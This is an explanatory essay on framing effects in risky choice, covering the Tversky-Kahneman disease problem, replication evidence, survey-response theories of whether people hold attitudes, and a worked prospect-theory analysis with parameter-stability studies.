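# What framing effects show about attitudes: gist, reference points and the view that there is no attitude

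## What a framing effect is, and how it came to count against having an attitude

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgement that comes from describing the same outcomes in different words. The standard example is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One programme had a certain outcome (the sure option), and the other would save everyone or no one (the gamble). Some students read about lives saved (the gain frame), and others read about lives lost (the loss frame).

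| | Gain frame (152 respondents) | Chose it | Loss frame (155 respondents) | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Gamble | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will | 28% | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will | 78% |

On the ordinary reading, both frames describe the same two programmes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so a reasonable person could favour either programme. But the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when only the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

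No one in this experiment answered both versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the group figures limit how many people would have done so if given both. If 72% of people take the sure option in the gain frame and 78% of similar people take the gamble in the loss frame, then between 50% and 72% would do both.

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between options that differ in risk and the wording changes how much risk they accept. In attribute framing, people judge a single thing on one dimension. For example, they rate a medical treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive than when told that 15% die.

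### Description invariance

Decision researchers count the result as a violation of description invariance, the requirement that preferences stay the same across equivalent descriptions of the options. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman compared this requirement with the other principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account on which a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Theorists had already given up some of the other principles in response to experiments that conflicted with them. But invariance is so basic that it goes unstated in most models, because they treat an option as a set of outcomes and probabilities and leave out the wording. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could describe both how people ought to choose and how they do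 choose.

They also described two ways in which a person could satisfy the requirement. One is to translate every description into a standard form before evaluating it, such as deaths out of 600. The other is to value outcomes and probabilities in proportion to their size, so that saving 600 lives counts three times as much as saving 200, and a one-third chance counts a third as much as certainty. A person who did the second would be indifferent between the two programmes under either wording. Most people apparently do neither. Our visual system does something like the translation without effort, so that we see a white circle as white and circular even from a sharp angle in dim light, but no comparable process converts "saved" into "die" when we choose.

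Tversky and Kahneman let the decision maker judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. They held that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if that person, on reflection, would regard them as describing the same problem. The respondents' own opinion therefore matters, and the evidence on it is mixed. When Tversky and Kahneman showed both versions of a problem to the same people and discussed the conflict with them, many wanted to keep both answers and also wanted to be consistent. They likened this to a visual illusion, which keeps its appeal after we have understood it. But McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that these reports are anecdotes without numbers. They cite two experiments that Frisch published in 1993, in which 69% and 47% of the people who had switched on the disease problem agreed that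 the two versions called for the same treatment. The other 31% and 53% did not think they had made an error.

### Size and replication

The effect is real, but smaller than the 1981 figures suggest. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) is the fullest recent survey, and it reports most results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, with more than 200 effect sizes from about 30,000 participants, gave 0.31. In 2018 he and Steiger repeated and extended it with a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only significant results, and the estimate rose to 0.52. Kühberger takes the upward correction to mean that publication bias is absent. Better evidence on that point comes from the Many Labs project, which pooled the results of all its participating laboratories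 whatever they found, and got 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave 0.61 on a closely related scale. The original result comes to about 1.05 on that scale, so later work has found an effect in the same direction but a little over half the size.

Across more than 40 studies that stayed close to the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame. Kühberger also describes a 2022 experiment by DeKay and colleagues that kept the problem's structure but varied almost everything else, including whether human lives, animals, crops or money were at stake, the size of the stakes, the probabilities (thirteen in all) and the order of the options. The average gap was about 26 points. The gap narrows when the probabilities are extreme, such as 1% or 99%, but *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* reports a sizeable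 effect even there, in a preregistered experiment with 807 participants. In the most recent large replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the work of DeKay and Dou (2024), *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, with 1,697 participants closely matched to US Census data and obtained the same effects. The size and even the direction of the shift depend a good deal on what the option descriptions include or leave out.

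Careful and numerate people respond to the wording too. Kühberger found no consistent link between susceptibility to framing and thinking style, and little influence of numeracy or age. In an experiment on lung cancer treatments by Tversky, McNeil and others, the share favouring radiation over surgery rose from 18% when the statistics gave survival rates to 44% when they gave death rates. The shift was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

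Still, groups can differ reliably even if many people would give the same answer in both frames. A fall from 63% to 41% implies only that at least 22% of people would switch. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, 71% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame, and about a fifth of participants individually showed the effect. That figure should be treated with some caution, because it covers only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and people who see two versions in a row may try to look consistent. But anyone who argues from framing effects that people generally lack attitudes has to address those who gave the same answer twice.

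### From inconsistent choices to missing attitudes

An attitude is a lasting state, such as a belief, preference or value, that guides what its holder says and does. Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that their respondents lacked attitudes. Their target was the theory of rational choice, and in 1981 they traced the reversal partly to "contradictory attitudes toward risks involving gains and losses". The stronger conclusion needs an argument of its own, which goes roughly like this:

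1. An attitude to an outcome should survive redescription. Someone who has an attitude to the survival of 200 people out of 600 has the same attitude when the outcome goes by the name of 400 deaths, because it is the same outcome.
2. Choices in the disease problem do not survive redescription.
3. So the people who made those choices had no attitude to the outcomes, and produced an answer only because somebody asked for one.

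The argument has force because we attribute attitudes to people partly to predict what they will do in situations nobody has described to them yet. If we cannot predict their answer without knowing the exact words of the question, we can reasonably ask what the attitude adds to the prediction.

Some critics argue that the experimenters did more than redescribe the same options, so the choices did not fail to survive redescription. Perhaps people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, in which case the sure option really is better in the gain frame. Or perhaps a speaker's choice of words carries information, as when a doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that the survival rate is unusually good. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, generally treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate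 different things. If they are right about the disease problem, a changed answer is not evidence either way about whether an attitude was there. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend the information account for attribute framing, are more doubtful here, because both options receive the same kind of wording and nobody has shown why describing outcomes as lives saved should suggest that the sure option in particular is better.

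On prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory, an attitude need not survive redescription. On prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can move that point. On fuzzy-trace theory, they apply their values to the gist of the options, the simple contrast between saving some people and saving none, or between some people dying and nobody dying. In both cases the values stay the same while the thing they apply to changes. This would be a format-bound attitude, one that is stable but applies to its object only as represented in a particular way. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, made a related point about the dollar figures people give when surveys ask what a public good is worth or when juries set punitive damages. They argued that these figures express attitudes rather than economic preferences,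 and that well-known features of attitudes explain why the figures show preference reversals and respond so little to the scale of the problem. If so, failing an economist's test of consistency does not show that a person lacks an attitude.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a person can have an attitude that fails to govern a particular choice. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases. When another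 86 people saw these two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. The first group also preferred more money to less, but the layout of the question kept them from seeing that this preference applied.

In the disease problem, by contrast, neither programme is plainly better, and here the sceptic may be partly right. A preference for fewer deaths does not settle a choice between two programmes with the same expected number of deaths. McKenzie and colleagues note that description invariance assumes that a rational person either ranks any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, and that human values are often too coarse for this. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 and have no settled answer to an offer at $15. A person can lack a ranking at that price and still have an attitude to the hat.

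### What each view predicts

If answers to the disease problem were pure noise, people might change their minds from one occasion to the next, but the wording would not push them towards either option. The two groups of 1981 would then have differed only by chance. The observed difference was 50 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference for samples of that size is about 6. Data from people who saw both versions also count against pure noise. If noise were the only cause, as many people should switch from the gamble to the sure option as from the sure option to the gamble, but in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment at most a few per cent could have switched against the usual direction. There may still be some noise alongside another cause, and Kühberger complains that neither prospect theory nor expected utility theory specifies how much to expect.

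The more serious rival is the view that people construct their preferences while answering rather than retrieve them from memory. A constructed preference can shift in a regular direction, because talk of deaths may well bring different considerations to mind than talk of rescue. Unlike its rivals, this view predicts that answers depend on how people reach them at the time, so changing the order in which people consider things should change the choice even when the wording stays the same. Query theory, one version of the view, holds that people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the frame affects which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that the effect of the frame on choice falls from a *d* of 0.92 to 0.39 when experimenters manipulate that order. This is decent evidence that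 some construction occurs, although the analysis also covers choices over time and choices between goods with several attributes, and manipulating the order does not eliminate the effect.

A format-bound attitude, by contrast, should lead the same person to give the same answer to the same format, whether asked again next week or after different preceding questions. A change of format should move the answer in a predictable direction, and going back to the first format should bring back the first answer. A poster by DeKay (2024) gives some support for predictable change. It reported that the positive or negative slant of the descriptions predicted choice shares very well across 18 ways of wording the options, with some framing effect left over. But those are figures for groups, and people who each construct an answer afresh could produce equally predictable shares. The respondents who still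 wanted both of their conflicting answers after talking the problem through are closer to what a format-bound attitude requires, but Tversky and Kahneman did not count them. Deciding between construction and a format-bound attitude requires repeated answers from the same people, first with the wording fixed while the procedure varies, and then with the procedure fixed while the wording varies.

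## The view that there is no attitude to find

The claim that people have no attitude to the outcomes in a framing problem can mean that their answers are close to random, so that a person who picks the sure option could as easily have picked the gamble. It can also mean that people construct their answers on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, in a way regular enough for others to predict. The political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case for randomness in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), while psychologists who study decisions have mostly argued for construction. Framing effects are strong evidence against randomness, but they are much what we would expect if people construct their preferences.

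### Converse's panel

Converse's evidence came from a survey in which the same American adults answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Each question was a short statement about policy, such as that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from voting records in Congress that about 18 in 20 members would have given the same answer twice.

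Converse used the timing of people's answers to test whether those who switched sides had changed their minds. If opinions drift, answers four years apart should resemble each other less than answers two years apart. On the private-business question, the correlation between the 1956 and 1958 answers was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Steady drift at that rate would have made the correlation between the 1956 and 1960 answers about 0.06. But on these questions generally, Converse could predict people's 1960 answers as well from their 1956 answers as from their 1958 answers.

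Converse concluded that the public was a mixture. Some people had a fixed opinion and never moved, and the rest had what he later called non-attitudes and answered at random each time. In such a mixture, the correlation between answers in two surveys depends only on the sizes of the two groups, so it is the same after four years as after two. Anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers, and the actual correlation was 0.004. Those who did not switch include everyone with a fixed opinion, plus some random respondents who repeated themselves by chance. Converse calculated that their 1958 and 1960 answers should correlate at 0.47, and the actual figure was 0.49. He put the share of the electorate with a real opinion on this question below 20%, and wrote that large portions of the public "do not have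 meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians have fought over for years.

The fit is impressive, but Converse picked this question because he expected it to fit best. The others fitted less well, and he supposed that a small third group had really changed its mind on them. The test also cannot distinguish his mixture from a public in which nobody answers at random. Suppose that half the public agree with the statement on three occasions out of four, and the other half on one occasion out of four. Then 62.5% of people give the same answer twice running, and the correlation is 0.25 however long the interval. Everyone who switched, in either direction, has given one answer of each kind. The order of the answers therefore gives no clue to which way a switcher leans, and the switchers' 1958 answers are again no guide to their 1960 answers. Among people who did not switch, the correlation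 would be the same as in a Converse mixture with the same overall figures. So Converse had good evidence that few people were changing their minds on this question, but much weaker evidence that the switchers had no leaning.

### Vague questions or mixed considerations

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions. In his model, each answer combines a person's real position with an error caused by vague questions and answer categories. If the positions are stable and the errors are independent each time, answers will correlate imperfectly, but equally well after two years and after four, as Converse found. Achen estimated the size of the errors, applied the estimates to Converse's data, and found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the vagueness. On this view, most respondents had stable attitudes.

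Converse had anticipated an objection of this kind. He found that people who had spontaneously shown concern about a subject, such as race, elsewhere in the interview answered the structured questions on it much more consistently. That is hard to explain if the wording was the problem. Achen, however, found that people across the population differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions.

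Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, have since tested whether better questions make answers more stable. They had people answer the same two-option question twice within a single survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone answered at random. Improved wordings of four questions from the American National Election Survey made no significant difference, which is a problem for Achen's explanation. Jenke and King also reject non-attitudes as the main cause, and attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decisions. The 23% figure cannot establish that by itself, since it would also result if 46% of people answered at random and the rest always gave the same answer. Jenke and King also rely on the many systematic findings from decades of surveys, which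 would be hard to understand if respondents had no preferences.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, think that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, which they call considerations. A question brings a few of these to mind, partly by chance and partly because something has recently raised them, and people answer by averaging those few. Zaller and Feldman therefore reject both the view that people have no attitude and the view that they have a hidden true one. Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side and that only one comes to mind at a time. That person will give the liberal answer on 80% of occasions, so their answers will vary even though their leaning is stable.

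To test this, they interviewed 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June, and asked what had gone through their minds. One respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention the schools. Among respondents who explained their answers immediately after giving them, those whose remarks all pointed the same way gave the same answer in both months 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. For those whose remarks divided evenly, the range was 50% to 59%, although there were only 7 to 11 of them per issue. Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether people would change their answers. The opposing considerations mostly came up in different months, so people like the teacher need not have felt torn in either interview.

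The theory also explains why earlier questions influence later answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when they were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. Zaller and Feldman cite work by Tourangeau and colleagues in which question order shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people with mixed feelings about an issue they thought important, but did not shift other people's answers. The theory's prediction that people who stopped to think before answering would draw on more considerations and give steadier answers failed. Their answers were no steadier, and those of the less informed may even have become less steady. The comparison is imperfect, though, because only one version of the questionnaire explicitly let people say they had no interest in the issue.

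Zaller and Feldman deny that most people have "true attitudes" on the issues pollsters ask about. But they describe each of the conflicting reactions as a genuine feeling, and the considerations can last even when the answers change. The teacher plausibly cared about schools and disliked big government in both months. The teacher had no settled view of how to combine the two.

### Building a preference on the spot

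Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, came to a similar view from experiments on gambles. In a story he borrows from Tversky and Thaler, one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, a second calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best. He limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments, jobs and gambles. In these cases people construct their preferences "on the spot" rather than reading them off a "master list".

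His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips |

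Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But they set a higher selling price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Of those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with an experiment that addressed 13 possible objections, but they found the same reversals.

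These answers are inconsistent but far from random. When people price a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, so a big prize pulls up the price. When they choose between bets, they give more weight to the probabilities. One reason may be that a price and a cash prize are both in dollars, which draws attention to the prize. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prize isn't money. Slovic and two colleagues found that they fell from 41% to 24% with prizes such as a film pass or a dinner for two. In an earlier study, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and home-run totals, until the two seemed equally good, and later asked them to choose between them. They tended to take the option that was better on the more important dimension, rather than picking at random as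 people with no preference might.

The same thing happens when lives are at stake. In a problem about highway safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other people saw the problem with one of the four figures missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. If both sets of answers had come from a stored trade-off between money and lives, they should have agreed. In a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people use whatever cues are available, even when these mislead them.

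Reversals disappeared in some market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But this result does not show whether the participants discovered what they had wanted all along, formed a preference through practice, or just learned to avoid the penalty.

### How much is there before the question

Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) sets out a range of positions on how much people bring to a question about their values. At one end, people already have articulated values on whatever we might ask about, and we only have to ask carefully. At the other end, they have a few basic values and must derive most particular answers from them. In between, they have worked out some answers and not others. Fischhoff expects people to have articulated values mainly on matters that are familiar and affect them personally, because they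 have had both the opportunity and a reason to think those matters through. An answer that someone has to derive depends more on the wording of the question, since different wordings can suggest different ways of deriving it.

A choice about 600 strangers falls near the end where people have only basic values, because hardly any respondent has had to choose between rescue programmes and live with the result. The basic value is very firm. Almost everyone already prefers saving 300 people for certain to saving 200 for certain. But that preference does not settle how much risk to take with lives, which most people will have to work out when asked. Familiarity may not help much, to judge by the physicians in the lung cancer experiment.

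Nick Chater goes further than Fischhoff or Slovic. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that there are no beliefs, motives or values, even basic ones, beneath the flow of conscious thought. He compares us with characters in novels. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under a train, but there is no fact beyond what Tolstoy wrote that could settle it. Chater thinks that real people also make up their explanations of themselves, so quickly and fluently that they believe they are reporting something already there.

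His evidence includes an experiment on choice blindness by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most people did not notice and explained why they had chosen it. This is good evidence that people can give reasons for a choice without access to what produced it. It is weaker evidence that they had no preference, because someone can slightly prefer one face and fail to keep track of that preference.

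In Chater's account, each improvised thought leaves traces in memory, and later thoughts draw on these as precedents, so people acquire habits and even characters. But then it is hard to say why such a precedent is not an attitude. If someone has repeatedly refused to gamble with other people's lives, and the memory of those refusals reliably leads them to refuse again, a lasting state is guiding what they say and do. Chater can still insist that this state is unlike the beliefs and values we think we find by looking inward. That would be an important discovery about what attitudes are, but it would not show that people have none.

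### What the direction of the effect rules out

In a note to his paper, Converse considered another explanation for the random answers in his survey data, which was that the people who gave them might have fully understood the question but been evenly torn between the two sides. If so, a slightly different wording should move them to one side, and each person's answers would start to become consistent over time. Converse found this implausible. He expected the same people to keep answering at random under any reasonable wording, because the whole subject was too remote from them.

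We can check whether respondents to the disease problem are like that. If some people had a fixed answer whatever the wording and everyone else tossed a coin, the two frames would give the same result, however many coin-tossers there were. The closest replications found a 22-point gap, which a mixture can produce only if the wording changes the odds for the people without a fixed answer. If those people are four-fifths of the public, as on Converse's private-business question, the gain frame must raise their chance of taking the sure option by more than 27 points, though they may still be answering partly by chance.

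None of this refutes what Converse said about electric power and housing. People may have no opinion about who should own power stations and still respond predictably to talk of death.

The constructive view can explain the direction of the effect by what each wording brings to mind, and Slovic names framing among the things to which constructed preferences are sensitive. A constructivist can also reply that a regular procedure for producing answers does not amount to an attitude to the thing the question is about. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine on the list. We can predict what they will order in an unfamiliar restaurant, but they have no attitude to that wine and may never have heard of it. Similarly, people who start from the prize when they price a bet will do the same with bets that are new to them, because the regularity lies in how they set prices. Someone who takes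 the sure option whenever a problem is about saving people may only be following a rule such as "take the certain benefit", in which case the answer reveals little about how that person values the two programmes.

This is the sceptic's strongest point. It fits DeKay and colleagues' finding of a framing effect across problems about people, animals, crops and money, since a rule about guaranteed benefits would apply to all of them. But the reply still relies on attitudes, though different ones. The wine drinker presumably wants to spend little without looking mean. People who fall back on the more important dimension when two options seem equal must already regard one dimension as more important. And a lasting disposition to treat sure gains differently from sure losses would itself guide people's choices, even if it is an attitude to gains and losses in general rather than to these 600 people.

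## Prospect theory: one scale of value, applied to gains and losses

Prospect theory is a detailed account of such a disposition. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain why people's choices between gambles depart from expected utility theory. They revised it and estimated its parameters in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992).

### From words to values

The theory divides a decision into two phases. In the first, which Kahneman and Tversky originally called editing and later framing, people form a representation of the options. This includes settling on a reference point, the level above which an outcome counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss. In the second phase, evaluation, they assign a value to each option as they have represented it and pick the one with the highest value.

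In the disease problem, the wording has its effect during editing. "200 people will be saved" encourages people to start from the 600 expected deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. Evaluation then uses only the resulting numbers, such as +200 and −400.

Evaluation uses two functions. The value function, *v*, turns the size of a gain or loss, *x*, into a subjective value:

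v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β control how fast people lose sensitivity as the amounts grow. With an exponent of 1, saving 600 lives would be worth three times as much as saving 200. With a smaller exponent, it is worth less than that, and 600 deaths are less than three times as bad as 200. The multiplier λ, the coefficient of loss aversion, measures how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size.

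The weighting function, *w*, turns the probability of an outcome, *p*, into a decision weight, the number by which people multiply the outcome's value:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

This formula is for gains, and the one for losses replaces γ with δ. If the exponent were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With exponents like those below, unlikely outcomes get more weight than their probability and likely ones get less, while certain outcomes keep a weight of 1.

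To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose between money gambles and lists of sure amounts, in three one-hour sessions several days apart. They fitted the functions to each student's choices and reported the medians.

| Symbol | What it controls | Median |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | Sensitivity to the size of gains and of losses | 0.88 for both |
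| λ | Weight of losses relative to gains | 2.25 |
| γ | Sensitivity to the probability of a gain | 0.61 |
| δ | Sensitivity to the probability of a loss | 0.69 |

The students' choices also show this pattern without any formula. At the median, a 50% chance of winning $100 was worth a sure $36, and a 50% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $42. Both amounts are less than the $50 that each gamble wins or loses on average. So the students tended to avoid risk when they could win and to accept it when they could lose.

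### The disease problem worked through

With lives in place of dollars, the same functions give these values:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame, sure option | 200^0.88 | 106 |
| Gain frame, gamble | 0.336 × 600^0.88 | 94 |
| Loss frame, sure option | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −439 |
| Loss frame, gamble | 0.564 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) | −353 |

Here 0.336 is the weight of a one-third chance of a gain, and 0.564 is the weight of a two-thirds chance of a loss. The other branch of each gamble leaves people at the reference point, so its value is zero. The sure option has the higher value in the gain frame (106 against 94), and the gamble has the higher value in the loss frame (−353 against −439). The same functions produce both choices, and only the reference point differs, from 600 deaths in the gain frame to no deaths in the loss frame.

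We can also measure the size of the shift by finding the certain outcome that is exactly as good as the gamble. In the gain frame, that outcome is 174 people saved, which is worse than the 200 that the sure option offers. In the loss frame, it is 313 deaths, which would leave 287 survivors. The change of reference point therefore makes the same gamble worth 113 more certain survivors.

Loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, plays no role in this result. The multiplier λ applies to both options in the loss frame and to neither in the gain frame, so changing it would not change either choice. Diminishing sensitivity is enough to produce the result. If people weighted outcomes by their actual probabilities, the sure option would still have the higher value in the gain frame, 106 to 93, and the gamble would still have the higher value in the loss frame, −418 to −439. Underweighting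 the two-thirds chance of disaster then makes the gamble look a good deal better. The explanation also does not need separate weighting functions for gains and losses, since using 0.61 for both, or 0.69 for both, gives the same choices. An explanation that needed a different setting for each frame would come close to restating the effect.

### What stays the same and what changes

On this account, people have a stable attitude to changes from a reference point. They value each further life saved a little less than the one before, mind each further death a little less than the one before, and give likely but uncertain outcomes less weight than their probability warrants. They have no ranking of the two programmes by who will be alive at the end, so they prefer a certain 200 survivors to the gamble from one reference point and prefer the gamble from the other.

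This instability has limits. The value function always rises, so the firm preference for saving 300 people over saving 200 holds at every reference point.

An attitude can be real even if it changes when the same options are described differently, as a comparison with temperature shows. If you have had one hand in cold water and the other in hot, a bowl of lukewarm water will feel warm to the first hand and cool to the second. This doesn't mean you have no sense of temperature, because each hand responds predictably to the change from what it was used to. But the comparison helps only if people's values for gains and losses are stable, which we can check by measuring them more than once.

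### How stable the values are

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 questions about money from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. In the pooled data, 94% of the questions replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that the 1979 paper had used to support the theory. One comparison, in which the same choice was presented as gains in one question and losses in the other, replicated in all 19 countries.

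Most effects were smaller than in 1979, though, and the weakest was the reflection effect, the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses. It replicated in 73% of the tests across questions and countries. This is a difficulty for the explanation of the disease problem, which depends on that switch. Prospect theory could account for 91% of people's choices, but expected utility theory could also account for nearly half of those.

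Ruggeri and colleagues questioned each person only once. Lau, Yoo and Zhao (2023), in *Temporal Stability of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, distinguish stability in a population, where the spread of preferences stays the same over time, from stability in an individual. The spread could stay the same even if every person's preferences changed, so only stability in individuals bears on whether a person has a lasting attitude.

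Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, fitted prospect theory to each person's choices for 64 people in two sessions, one week apart. In each session, participants answered 138 problems about money lotteries with outcomes from −€1,000 to €1,200, and the experimenters played out one of the chosen lotteries for payment. Only 38 of the problems appeared in both sessions. Every parameter correlated between the two sessions, and people's own parameters predicted their choices better than a fixed set did.

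Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) reanalysed these data in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* and found that the average parameters hardly changed from the first week to the second. The exponent of the value function went from 0.53 to 0.55, and loss aversion from 1.30 to 1.21. Each participant's parameters from the first week predicted their choices in the second better than chance.

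In *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013) report only moderate correlations for individuals. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The model includes a parameter for how consistently people pick the option they value more, and in the 2014 analysis, estimates of this parameter and of the value function's exponent had a correlation of −0.92. Quite different combinations of the two can therefore fit the same choices almost equally well, so a person's estimated exponent can change from week to week even if their preferences do not.

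But this can't explain all the instability. In *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*, Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012) tested 86 people twice, a month apart, using a method they developed to take account of such trade-offs. The averages were remarkably stable, but a third of the participants changed significantly. In the 1992 experiment, the values students gave the same gamble in successive sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average. Yet at probabilities of 50% or more, all 25 students mostly avoided risk with gains and mostly sought it with losses. The general pattern seems to be steadier than the exact values.

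This is a reason not to read much into the exact figures for the disease problem. In the 1992 calculation, the gap between the two options is about seven times as large in the loss frame as in the gain frame. If larger gaps make people's choices more uniform, as Scheibehenne and Pachur's model assumes, the majority for the gamble in the loss frame should be far larger than the majority for the sure option in the gain frame. But in the original experiment and the closest replications, the two majorities differed by at most six percentage points.

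The average parameters from Glöckner and Pachur's participants give the opposite imbalance. With these parameters and their slightly different weighting function, the sure option is well ahead in the gain frame (about 17 to 11), while the two options nearly tie in the loss frame (−31.1 to −30.5). Both sets of parameters predict a shift in the right direction, but neither predicts its shape correctly. This may be partly because both come from choices about money. Pachur reports in *An affect-based computational framework for modeling risky choice with nonmonetary outcomes* that the theory does less well with outcomes such as the side effects of medicines, possibly because emotion matters more in those choices.

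The estimates depend on how researchers measure them, which is a harder problem for the view that values are stable. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average exponents, about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, agree with the theory. But the estimates vary enormously between studies, and the best predictor of the result is the method, such as whether people make single choices between two options or work through a list of choices.

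Someone who thinks people construct their preferences would expect this. Imai and colleagues warn that studies using different methods may also differ in other ways, so the method may not be the cause. Even if it is, those who think an attitude is tied to a format can say that the format includes the method as well as the wording. But each such concession narrows the attitude and makes it less useful for predicting what people will do elsewhere.

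Stable parameters also need not come from stable values. In *How the twain can meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) fitted prospect theory to choices produced by simple rules of thumb and found that the rules produced characteristic parameter profiles. Someone who always follows the same rule could therefore have the same parameters every week without weighing values against probabilities. People may also combine strategies. Kühberger describes a 2023 study in which Huizenga and colleagues compared four formal models of risky-choice framing and found that a hybrid fitted most people best. The retests are good evidence that something lasting guides choices between money gambles, but weaker evidence that it is the value function.

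### Where the reference point comes from

The worked calculation assumes that "saved" puts the reference point at 600 deaths and "die" puts it at zero deaths. Neither the value function nor the weighting function implies this. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that "no formal theory of framing is available", though they think psychologists have learned a fair amount about the rules of framing.

The disease problem allows other reference points. Kühberger notes that it offers nothing to gain, because lives can only be lost. People who start from the present, when everyone is alive, should choose the gamble in both frames. People who start from the forecast of 600 deaths should choose the sure option in both. If we infer a person's reference point from their choice, prospect theory fits any choice, so it can't predict which one they will make.

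A defender can avoid this by fixing the reference point in advance, with a rule that "saved" signals a gain and "die" a loss, and then testing what else follows. If the choice is between saving 30 people for certain and a 5% chance of saving all 600, the 1992 parameters value the gamble above the sure option in both the gain frame (37 to 20) and the loss frame (−533 to −599), because people overweight small chances. If the sure option saves 570 and the gamble has a 95% chance of saving everyone, the sure option has the higher value in both frames.

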